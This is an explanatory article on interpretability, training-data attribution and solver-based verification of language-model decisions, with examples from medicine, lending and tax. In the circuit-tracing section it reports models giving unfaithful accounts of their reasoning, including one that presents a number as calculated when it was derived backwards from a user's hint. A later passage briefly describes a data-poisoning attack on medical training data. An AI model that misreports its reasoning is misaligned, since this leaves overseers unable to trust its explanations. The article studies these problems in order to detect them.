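Besides attention, a transformer layer has a block of units called neurons, which process the information at each token. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers build a replacement model that is easier to read:

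1. They train a second network to reproduce the output of the neurons using features. For Haiku it has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. Many features respond to one recognisable concept, which the researchers identify from the texts that activate it.
2. For the prompt they want to explain, they put the features in place of the neurons, copy the attention weights from the original model, and add a correction wherever the features miss the original values. The replacement then gives exactly the same output.
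3. They calculate the direct effect of each active feature on each later one by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection.
4. They remove the features with little influence on the output and group similar ones by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the main routes from the prompt to the output.
5. They test the graph by suppressing or boosting features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as expected.

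The last step is essential because the replacement can match the output and still get there by a different route.

In the medical example, the prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. It asks which other symptom to check for. Haiku answered visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active, although the word isn't in the prompt. The pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by the blood pressure. These features activated others for visual problems and for protein in the urine, the model's other likely answer. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active.

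When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of those bile disorders. This is direct evidence that the model used an unstated diagnosis to choose its question. In this case its written rationale, which named preeclampsia, agreed with the graph.

The method gave less clear-cut results for a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, which would help distinguish heart failure from a blocked coronary artery. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two diagnoses.

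Circuit tracing of how Claude added 36 and 59 contradicted the model's own explanation. In the traced circuit, the model estimated the sum at about 92 and got the last digit from a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature was active in unexpected places, such as a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

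The method also showed a model working backwards from a suggested answer. Haiku had to multiply a cosine it couldn't compute by 5, and the prompt said the user had got 4. The chain of thought gave the cosine as 0.8, as if the model had calculated it, but the graph showed that the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the multiplication by 5 that came next. Suppressing the features for those numbers moved the model away from 0.8. A hint test can detect that a suggested answer had an effect, but the graph also let the researchers see which written step it had corrupted.

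### What circuit tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, the features miss some of what the neurons do, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. The graph represents the missing part as error nodes, which nobody can interpret or trace further back.

Without the corrections, the replacement is much less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a small 18-layer model, on tokens the model predicted correctly but without great confidence. The replacement chose the same next token as the model only half the time. It predicted the effects of changing a feature reasonably well one layer later, but much worse over many layers.

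Copying the attention weights causes a different problem, because the graph can't show why the model attended to one part of the text and not another. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because "B" was the label of the correct option, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. This gap is serious in medicine, where many tests of language models use multiple-choice questions. It could matter as much for a ten-page loan file if the decision depended on which pages the model attended to.

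Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, hosts replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes the replication by Goodfire, an AI company. An open-source program, *circuit-tracer*, lets anyone build these graphs for models that already have trained features, and then change the features to test the result. A bank that uses an openly available model could try the program, but it would need a specialist to interpret each graph.

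### From mathematics to medicine and lending

Most measurements of individual steps come from mathematics problems and small open models, because software can easily tell whether two mathematical answers are the same and small models need less computing power for repeated runs. At 50 continuations per step, a chain of 300 steps takes about 15,000 continuations. The results may not carry over to larger models or to tasks that depend more on judgement.

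Step importance would in some ways be easy to measure for loan decisions, because the answer is either "approve" or "decline". A bank could measure it on a sample of its own files if its model can continue from a partly written chain of thought. Treatment plans would be harder, because someone would first have to decide when two plans count as the same answer.

Research on the internal workings of medical models is still less detailed. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2026) used four techniques, including removing whole layers, to map where five models process patients' ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. In Llama 3.3 70B, the first half of the layers processed most of the medical knowledge. Such a map could help researchers decide where to look, but it couldn't show a doctor which sentence changed a diagnosis.

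## Tracing a decision to the training data

Saliency maps, chains of thought and circuit tracing describe what happens after a model receives a prompt, but they don't show where the model learned something. Suppose a hospital's model gives the maximum daily dose of drug X as 40 mg, when the correct figure is 4 mg. A pharmacist can catch the error by looking up the dose, but to prevent a repeat, the hospital needs to know whether the figure came from a bad record, an unreliable web page or no particular text.

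Researchers use four methods to search the training data for an explanation of a model's decision. Data maps show how hard each example was to learn, embedding maps show which texts are similar, and exact-match search finds identical wording. The fourth method, influence functions, estimates what the model would do if a text had been missing from its training, and is the only one designed to measure cause.

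### Data maps

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, introduced data maps for models that choose among fixed labels. Training usually passes through labelled data several times, and each pass is an epoch. After each epoch, the software records the probability that the model gives to an example's recorded label. It then plots the mean of these probabilities (confidence) against their standard deviation (variability):

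μᵢ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

σᵢ = √[ (1/E) Σₑ (pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ) − μᵢ)² ]

Here E is the number of epochs, xᵢ is the text, yᵢ is its recorded label, and pₑ is the model's probability after epoch e. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its model for four epochs on questions that each come with a list of possible doses:

| Recorded answer | Probability after each epoch | Confidence | Variability | Region of the map |
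|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X: 4 mg | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.06 | Easy to learn |
| Drug X: 40 mg | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 | Hard to learn |
| Drug Y: 10 mg | 0.20, 0.90, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Ambiguous |

The hard-to-learn region is a good place to look for labelling mistakes. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to flag mislabelled examples from their confidence alone, then checked a sample by hand. On a set of common-sense questions, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. On a set of sentence pairs, the figures were 76% and 4%.

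Data maps are therefore useful for cleaning a dataset, but they explain individual answers poorly because the map is the same whatever the user asks. The "40 mg" record probably didn't even cause a wrong answer, since the model never gave its label a probability above 0.10. If the model had learned the error, the record could appear among the easy examples, where reviewers would be unlikely to look for it. Data maps also need labels and repeated epochs, so they suit fine-tuning data better than the web text that makes up most of a model's training data.

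### Embedding maps

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software embeds the answer and every training text, then ranks the training texts by their cosine similarity to the answer, a · b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Madsen and colleagues built this kind of search into Steerling-8B, using the model's own representations. They say the search measures similarity and does not show whether a training text influenced the answer.

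Embeddings can also reflect shared words rather than shared meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that both base and instruction-tuned models sometimes place a sentence closer to one with the same words but a different meaning than to a true paraphrase. This is a concern for doses, because "the maximum is 4 mg" and "the maximum is 40 mg" differ by a single character.

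Drawing the map in two dimensions adds another error. Embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and software often keeps only the two directions in which the whole collection varies most. Suppose the answer is at (0, 0, 0), text A is at (1, 0, 0) and text B is at (0.5, 0, 2). A is at a distance of 1 from the answer and B is at about 2.1. If the plot drops the third coordinate, B appears at a distance of 0.5, closer than A.

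In *Find By Idea*, a master's thesis at Hasselt University, Martens (2025) reduced 4,096 dimensions to two, but the plot sometimes showed the second most similar text closer to the prompt than the most similar one. Martens switched to drawing rings around the prompt, using each text's similarity to set the radius of its ring. The rings keep each text's distance from the prompt accurate, but texts on neighbouring rings may not resemble each other.

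### Exact-match search

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that searches the full training data of the OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes along with their data. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search works as follows:

1. The software finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
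2. It keeps the stretches that are long and contain rare words. A response of 458 tokens keeps 23 of them.
3. It fetches up to 10 documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and merges excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, by how well they match the prompt and response as a whole.

The search is fast because it uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so finding a passage is like looking up a word in a dictionary. It takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response.

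Small changes in wording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a match into shorter pieces that many documents shared, and for passages longer than 15 tokens, the true source often dropped from the top of the ranking. A model that writes "milligrams" where its source had "mg" could cause the same problem.

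Matches may also miss the decision itself, which is the most important part of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. A low share is unsurprising because a decision is only a few words long, but a response can still have many matches and none in its decision. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the response or as evidence that it is true.

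### Influence functions

To find out directly whether a document mattered, a developer could retrain the model without it and compare the answers. Doing that for billions of documents is impossible, so influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document and z′ is the answer in question. L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. The gradients ∇L show how each text's loss responds to a small change in each parameter. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves. The sharper the curve, the less the parameters would shift if one document were removed. A positive score means that leaving z out of training would make the answer less likely.

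Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which predicts a dose from past records with the loss ½(θ − dose)². Training sets θ to the average dose, so three records of 4 mg and one of 40 mg give θ = 13. H is 1, and the gradient for the 40 mg record is 13 − 40 = −27. The estimated effect of leaving that record out is H⁻¹∇L(z)/n = −27/4 = −6.75, which would lower θ to 6.25. Retraining without it would actually lower θ to 4. With 999 records of 4 mg and one of 40 mg, the estimate is within 0.1% of the true change, because removing one record in a thousand changes the data very little.

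The theory fits language models less well because the formula assumes that training ended at a point where the loss curves upwards in every direction, and developers usually stop before that. Sindlinger and colleagues also point out that the effect of leaving out one document varies with the randomness of retraining and may not reveal the effect of a group of documents. If 50 web pages give the wrong dose, removing any one of them may change almost nothing.

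The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it has 64 billion billion entries. Researchers have several ways around this:

- GradSim leaves the Hessian out and compares the two gradients directly.
- TrackStar, from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers and estimates the curvature from the gradients themselves. It also scales every gradient to the same length, so that long documents don't dominate.
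- K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer with smaller matrices. *TiKMiX* (2025) credits a variant, EK-FAC, with letting Anthropic researchers apply influence functions to models with 50 billion parameters in 2023.

Even with compression, TrackStar's index of 365 million passages takes up 87 terabytes.

Better approximations wouldn't settle every disagreement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used an image classifier simple enough for them to calculate influence exactly. The ranking of training examples still changed when they measured the model's raw output instead of its loss, or gave an example extra weight instead of removing it. So the hospital would have to decide whether to look for the documents that made "40 mg" likely or the ones that made it more likely than "4 mg", which may be different documents.

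### What each method might return for the wrong dose

| Method | Possible result | What a reviewer could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Data map | A fine-tuning record for drug X with the answer "40 mg", in the hard-to-learn region | Someone should correct the record, but it may not have caused the answer |
| Embedding map | Five texts about drug X's dose, four with 4 mg and one with 40 mg | The training data conflict, so the answer needs checking |
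| Exact-match search | "The maximum daily dose is 40 mg" on a page about another drug | The model could have copied the wording, but the page isn't evidence about drug X |
| Influence function | A dosing table for a related drug, and several pages that only name drug X | These are candidates for a retraining test |

The hospital could run that test on its fine-tuning data by removing the suspect records, fine-tuning again a few times and checking whether the dose changes. It probably couldn't afford to run the test on the original training data. Even *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 GPU hours to check its influence estimates by retraining.

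### Is similar text also influential?

Chang and colleagues tested this on a model with 8 billion parameters, using 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. For each fact, they used each of three methods to pick ten passages from the model's training data. They then trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

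| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Embeddings | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search and embeddings were much better at finding text that states the fact, but TrackStar found text that changed the model more. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar selected raised the probability by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for sentences known to state the fact.

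The comparison somewhat favours TrackStar because TrackStar ranks passages by their gradients, and a training step follows the gradient. The test also measures the effect of training the current model on a passage again. A page from which the model learned the fact early in training might have little further effect.

Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models with and without the relevant text. They removed sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, along with other mentions of the rarer names. For facts with enough support in Wikipedia, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the models could often get the answer from less direct evidence. The researchers also examined facts that a model knew only when it had trained on the removed text. Of the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked most influential, on average only 19% mentioned both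 parts of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. These models were the size of GPT-2, and Chang and colleagues found that influential text states the fact more often for larger models.

A model may give a wrong answer that appears nowhere in its training data. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 wrong answers and found a supporting passage for 28.5% of them. Many of the supported answers were defensible, such as calling the comedian Ricky Gervais an actor. More often, the influential passages matched only part of the question, which suggests the model was guessing from partial information. If the hospital's model guessed 40 mg because similar drugs have that limit, the training data would contain no false page to delete.

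The choice of method therefore matters a great deal. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. Gradient scores predicted the rankings from embeddings or keyword search at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. There is also no agreed best method to hold them to. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the leading method changed from task to task.

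### Medical and legal text

These tests mostly use facts about people and places, and none of them traces a loan decision. In medicine, the most direct evidence comes from altering the training data. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training set. Replacing one token in 100,000 with medical misinformation was enough to produce harmful models. Drug names were among the rarest medical terms in The Pile, so there may be few correct statements about a drug to outweigh a false one.

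The legal evidence is less direct. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) compared saliency scores across four models trained on different amounts of legal text. The scores varied roughly with how much each model had depended on legal text in training. This suggests that the training data affect how a model processes a case, but the comparison doesn't identify which documents are responsible.

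### Showing training examples to users

Martens proposed putting similar training examples beside a chatbot's reply, so that users without technical knowledge could judge whether to trust it. The screen shows the three most similar examples on a podium, with their sources and similarity scores. The software looks these examples up separately, whereas a model reads a retrieved document before it answers. Martens acknowledges that the examples don't explain why the model gave its answer.

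Martens fine-tuned a small Llama model on 32 questions and answers about the Academy Awards, NASA and the Nobel Prize. Twenty people each asked the model six questions with the training examples visible and six without them. One question in each set had two conflicting answers in the training data, and the model always gave the wrong one. Participants rated their trust in each reply from 1 to 5.

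| Average trust | Question with conflicting training data | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples hidden | 3.18 | 2.99 |
| Examples shown | 3.06 | 4.75 |

Martens concludes that the examples made trust more appropriate. They helped people tell the two kinds of question apart, but average trust in the wrong answers barely fell, and almost all of the improvement came from higher trust in the other replies. Some participants still trusted the wrong answers fully, while others rejected them outright, often because one of the conflicting examples listed chatgpt.com as its source.

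The setting was also unusually easy, because the examples on screen normally included the exact question with its answer, so participants could look it up. A doctor who asks about an unusual patient would see cases that only resemble the patient's, and might trust a wrong answer more because the cases look familiar.

### Access to the training data

All of these methods need the training data, and most major developers keep theirs secret. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 95 publications and concluded that nobody can trace data through a system that doesn't disclose it. A model's parameters contain no links back to their sources. *MedCite* (2025) found that general models agreed with doctors more closely than specialised medical models did on whether a source supports a medical statement. The researchers suspected that the general models had trained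 on more medical literature, but they couldn't check because the training data was undisclosed.

A published list of sources may not be enough to trace a decision. Martens knew which datasets the developers had used for the original Llama model, but the data came to more than 4.7 terabytes and might have changed since, so the search in the thesis covered only the fine-tuning data.

Hospitals and banks have the opposite problem: they can search their own records but may not be able to show them. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) lists medical models whose developers continued training on biomedical text such as research papers or MIMIC hospital notes. If such a model displayed its nearest training examples, a doctor could read another patient's notes. Similarly, the loan officer who sees two past files beside a refusal learns about two other people's debts, and passing the files on to the applicant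 would be worse. Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace can expose personal information even when the training data came from the public web.

Removing names from the records helps protect privacy, but a rare disease or an unusual debt can still identify someone. The bank could instead let an internal auditor search the records and give the applicant only a summary. The applicant, who can't see the files, would then have to trust the auditor's reading of them.

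## Handing the inference to a logic solver

A bank could also use the language model only to translate the policy and the loan file into rules and facts, and have a solver make the decision from them. The solver's proof would then be a faithful trace, because its steps produced the result. But the solver works from the translation, so it can't correct a mistake the model made while translating.

### From text to proof

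Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, describe the process in three stages. A language model translates the problem into a formal language, a solver computes the answer, and the system puts the answer back into words. In Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, the bank's policy fits on one line:

`decline(X) :- income(X, I), debts(X, D), D > 0.40 * I, \+ guarantor(_, X).`

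Here `:-` means "if", the commas mean "and", and `\+` means that the solver can't prove what follows. In words, the bank declines applicant X if X's debts are more than 40% of X's income and the solver can't find a guarantor for X. For the applicant with an income of 4,000 and debts of 1,800, the model adds two facts:

`income(applicant, 4000).`

`debts(applicant, 1800).`

The solver starts from the goal `decline(applicant)` and works backwards through the rule:

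1. It finds the income, 4,000, and the debts, 1,800.
2. It calculates 40% of 4,000, which is 1,600, and confirms that 1,800 is more.
3. It searches for a guarantor and finds none.
4. Every condition holds, so it concludes `decline(applicant)`.

As with any ordinary program, running it again gives the same result.

Now suppose the applicant had also written "My brother will stand surety". The brother is promising to pay if the applicant doesn't, so he is a guarantor and the policy gives no reason to refuse. The model might translate the sentence as `stands_surety(brother, applicant)` and fail to link it to the policy's term, `guarantor`. The solver would then find no guarantor and conclude `decline(applicant)` as before. The decision would be wrong even though the proof is valid. The proof also doesn't cover the wording of the letter to the applicant, which could misstate even a correct result.

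A reviewer could catch this mistake by comparing step 3 with the file, but not by checking only that each step follows from the one before. One more rule would fix the mistake for later applicants: `guarantor(Y, X) :- stands_surety(Y, X).`

Prolog makes this kind of mistake more dangerous because it treats anything it can't prove as false. A file that never mentions a guarantor leads to the same refusal as a file that records that there isn't one. Some other solvers distinguish these cases and would report that the refusal doesn't follow unless someone states that the applicant has no guarantor.

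Logic programs for law are much older than language models. Sergot and colleagues published the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986, and Sherman did the same for Canada's income tax act in 1987. Language models could automate the translation from text into logic. Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, combined a language model with a solver. Beiser and colleagues say that both reported substantial improvements over prompting a model alone.

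Beiser and colleagues measured two ways a translation can fail. The execution rate is the share of translations that the solver can run, and the execution accuracy is the share of those that give the right answer. Multiplying them gives the overall accuracy, so if 90% of translations run and 80% of those are right, the system answers 72% of problems correctly. Software can detect a translation that doesn't run and pass the case to a person, but there is no such warning when a translation runs with the wrong meaning, as in the surety example.

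One study tested four formal languages with seven models on artificial logic problems. Average overall accuracy ranged from 46% for Pyke, a language of if-then rules, to 65% for first-order logic, which can also express "every" and "some". The best language varied between models, so a bank would need to test its own combination of model and language. The problems were too easy to show much benefit from a solver for a strong model. DeepSeek-V3 reached 99.8% with chain-of-thought alone and 100% with its best solver set-up.

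### One hundred tax cases

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) ran a harder test in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*. They used the 100 invented cases in the SARA dataset that ask how much tax someone owes. SARA is built from nine sections of the US federal tax code, which its creators edited to remove ambiguities. An answer counted as correct only if it was right to the nearest dollar.

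They compared three methods:

- In direct calculation, the model reads the statutes and the case and works out the tax itself.
- In the basic solver method, the model reads the same text and writes a Prolog program containing the rules and facts it needs.
- In the hand-coded method, people have already translated the statutes. The model translates only the case, with five similar cases and their correct translations as examples.

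If a program failed to run properly or took more than 10 seconds, the system abstained and the case went to a human tax preparer. In a stricter version, the system produced two answers and abstained unless they matched.

Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what the mistakes would cost. If yᵢ is the correct tax in case i and ŷᵢ is the system's answer, the cost is:

| Result | Cost of case i |
|---|---|
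| Tax too high | ŷᵢ − yᵢ |
| Tax too low by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of yᵢ | 0.2 × (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) |
| Abstention | $270 |
| Correct, or too low by a smaller amount | $0 |

The expected cost is the average over all cases. The 20% is the US penalty for a substantial understatement, and $270 is what the average American spends on filing taxes. If the correct tax is $10,000, an answer of $10,400 costs $400, and an answer of $4,000 costs $1,200. An answer of $6,000 costs nothing, which understates the real cost because someone would still have to correct the return.

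| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270.00 |
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3, basic solver | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1, basic solver | 38 | 10 | 52 | $249.64 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5, basic solver | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
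| GPT-5, hand-coded rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-4.1, hand-coded rules | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |

The basic solver method helped o3 a great deal. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 got fewer cases right with it, mostly because they often failed to write a program that ran. But they also gave fewer wrong answers, so their expected costs still fell. Smaller models could hardly do the task. A reasoning model with 32 billion parameters abstained on 97 of the 100 cases.

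With hand-coded rules, GPT-5 gave 86 correct answers at an expected cost of $15.78. The article's text gives this cost for a version that answers twice, but its results table gives it for GPT-5 answering once. The table must be right, because the version that answers twice abstained 10 times, and those abstentions alone add $27 to its average cost.

Expected cost depends heavily on a few large errors. GPT-4.1 got one more case right than GPT-5 with hand-coded rules, yet its expected cost was almost 16 times as high. By the study's formula, GPT-5's nine wrong answers cost $228 in total and GPT-4.1's eight cost about $23,400. With only 100 cases, one or two large errors can reverse a ranking, and the 90% margin of error on GPT-4.1's expected cost was larger than the estimate.

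Part of the savings comes from abstention, which doesn't require a solver. When DeepSeek-R1 calculated the tax directly twice and abstained if the answers differed, it got 66 cases right and 12 wrong. The expected cost was $94.20, lower than for any of its solver versions. In that comparison, the solver's advantage is a program that an auditor can inspect, since direct calculation produces only a chain of thought that may be unfaithful.

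One method can also be used to check another. When the system accepted GPT-4.1's answer only if direct calculation and the hand-coded method agreed, it got 47 cases right and none wrong, and passed the other 53 to a person. A hospital or bank with enough staff to review those 53 cases might prefer that result to 87 right and 8 wrong.

A reasoning model can be worse at translation than a chat model. With hand-coded rules, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 got 78 cases right, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, got 40. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that long chains of thought may distract a model from the simpler job of imitating the example translations.

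### New figures and conflicting facts

SARA has been public since 2020, so a model may have seen its cases in training. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, May 2026) tested for this by showing models an original case among reworded versions and asking which one was in the dataset. After correction for chance, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o scored 25–29%.

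Kordjamshidi and colleagues then changed the numbers in the cases, the tax rules or both, and worked out the new answers with Prolog. For yes/no questions without arithmetic, they only reworded the cases. The table averages the results for 12 models. The solver method used hand-coded rules, and the "changed" columns show results with new numbers in both the cases and the rules.

| Questions | Direct, original | Direct, changed | Solver, original | Solver, changed |
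|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of tax | 58% | 50% | 83% | 80% |
| Yes/no, with arithmetic | 93% | 78% | 94% | 92% |
| Yes/no, without arithmetic | 89% | 88% | 79% | 79% |

Direct answers lost much more accuracy than the solver method when the numbers changed. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination had inflated the earlier scores. This is plausible, but some of the new yes/no questions may also have been harder, since the tax amounts in their false statements were only 1–5% off. The solver method also had help because it received the changed rules already in code, whereas someone has to update the program when a real tax rule changes.

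For yes/no questions without arithmetic, such as whether someone counts as a dependent, direct answers were about 10 percentage points better than the solver's. These questions leave the solver little to calculate, and translating them can introduce errors. The solver also helps stronger models less. On the original tax amounts, it raised GPT-4o from 10% to 82%, but GPT-5.1 only from 82% to 83%.

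Real files also contain mistakes. *Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, September 2026) added contradictions to SARA cases, such as a couple described as filing both jointly and separately. It tested six models without a solver and told them to give no figure if the facts didn't determine the tax.

Four of the models came within 10% of the correct tax on 89–97% of the clean cases. When the facts conflicted, they abstained at most 15% of the time, and in 63–76% of cases they returned the answer to the clean version with no sign that anything was wrong. When Sadowski and Chudziak asked the same models only to check the facts, the models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions. Adding this check and abstaining whenever it found a conflict reduced accuracy on clean cases by at most about 5 percentage points.

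A solver might not catch these conflicts. If the model translates only one of the two statements, the conflict never reaches the solver. Even if the model translates both, Prolog doesn't check facts for consistency, so someone would have to write a rule that a couple can't file both ways. The separate check needs few resources, so a bank could run it on every loan file before the translation. The check was weaker on conflicts that depend on a legal definition. The four accurate models flagged 95–97% of conflicts about joint and separate filing, but only 30–59% of those between having a child and having no dependents. Some of the unflagged cases may not be real conflicts, because a child counts as a dependent only under certain conditions.

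### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon uses solvers for a different job, which is to check whether a chatbot's answer follows from a company's policy. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how these Automated Reasoning checks work:

1. A language model translates the policy document into formal rules, which experts can review and correct.
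2. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion.
3. A solver compares the three translations. At the strictest setting, the system accepts a translated claim only if all three support it.
4. The solver then tests the claim against the policy. It reports whether the conclusion must be true, must be false or could be either, or whether the premises themselves contradict the policy.

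In the loan example, a file that doesn't mention a guarantor would get the result "could be either", along with a scenario in which there is a guarantor and the refusal doesn't follow. That would prompt a loan officer to ask the applicant about a guarantor, whereas the Prolog program would decline the loan.

In an example from Bayless and colleagues, the solver finds something that people and models easily miss. A park charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, and anyone who uses a discount pays a $10 fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits that cost $0.60 per dollar of value, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. Visitors also pay a 10% tax on whatever they spend.

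A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a visit in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly says no. The visit costs $35.75 without credits, but $35.34 in total if the senior buys $15 of credits for $9. The solver found this cheaper option, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

Amazon's main measure is soundness, the share of all decisions in which the system does not wrongly confirm a statement. At the strictest setting, the system wrongly confirmed 13 statements in 1,566 decisions, so its soundness was 99.2%. But it confirmed only 163 of the 1,047 valid statements.

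| Method | Soundness | Share of valid statements confirmed | Share of confirmations that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, three translations must agree | 99.2% | 15.6% | 7.4% |
| Solver, one translation | 98.6% | 31.7% | 6.2% |
| Three language models judge, all must agree | 98.3% | 29.0% | 7.9% |

Soundness is a misleading guide to how far a user can trust a confirmation, because a system that never confirmed anything would score 100%. A user who sees the label "valid" needs to know how often that label is wrong, which here is 7.4% of the time, or about 1 in 14. Three language models without a solver did almost as well by this measure and confirmed nearly twice as many valid statements. Requiring the translations to agree halved the number of valid statements the solver confirmed without making its confirmations more reliable.

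Human review of the rules helped more. After Bayless and colleagues spent several hours correcting the rules for the airline Ryanair's refund policy, the share of valid statements confirmed rose from 25.0% to 45.5%, and wrong confirmations fell from two to none. But the test had only 62 statements, and the reviewers could have used about two-thirds of them while correcting the rules.

One error in the automatic version resembled the surety mistake. Under the policy, passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but a later section lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to board. The model had translated the general rule without the exceptions, so the system reported that a correct answer about a passenger refused boarding contradicted the policy. It also showed the two conflicting rules, from which the reviewers could see what to fix.

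The system uses fixed templates such as "if … then …" to put the rules into English for non-experts. No language model rewrites them, so this step can't introduce a new error of meaning. A bank could use similar templates for its letters to applicants. Reviewing the rules for a long policy is still a lot of work. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules.

### Prescribing a drug and reading company accounts

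Medical decisions rarely follow from a single rule, because doctors have to weigh evidence of different quality. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Reasoning*, a July 2026 position paper by Marcos, Tzavellos and Nanda, proposes that a language model extract the evidence from medical abstracts and that fixed rules weigh it for each patient. Its example is whether to prescribe semaglutide for obesity. The main trial found an average weight loss of 14.9%. The trials also found stomach and bowel side effects, and later safety reports gave conflicting signs of psychiatric harm.

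| Patient | How the rules weigh the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity only | No listed risk applies to this patient, so the benefit is unopposed | Prescribe |
| Obesity and a stomach or bowel condition | The benefit has stronger evidence, but the risk is specific to this patient and manageable | Undecided |
| Obesity and a history of depression | The benefit has stronger evidence, but the possible harm is extremely severe | Withhold |

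A doctor who disagrees with a result can find the rule responsible. The "undecided" result is also useful, because the system abstains and shows the doctor both sides. But the last two patients get different results because someone judged that psychiatric harm is severe enough to override better evidence of benefit, and that stomach problems aren't. The doctor can see this judgement in the rules, but that doesn't justify it. Marcos and colleagues haven't yet tested the system, and they note that false or misclassified evidence from the language model would carry through to the recommendation.

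*VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) applies formal rules to questions about company accounts. It uses Amazon's method to write more than 80 rules, such as that free cash flow equals operating cash flow minus capital expenditures. Giving the model a calculator, a programming tool and web search raised the share of correct answers from 52.4% to 90.4%, as graded by another language model. Adding the rules produced a much smaller further gain, to 94.7%.

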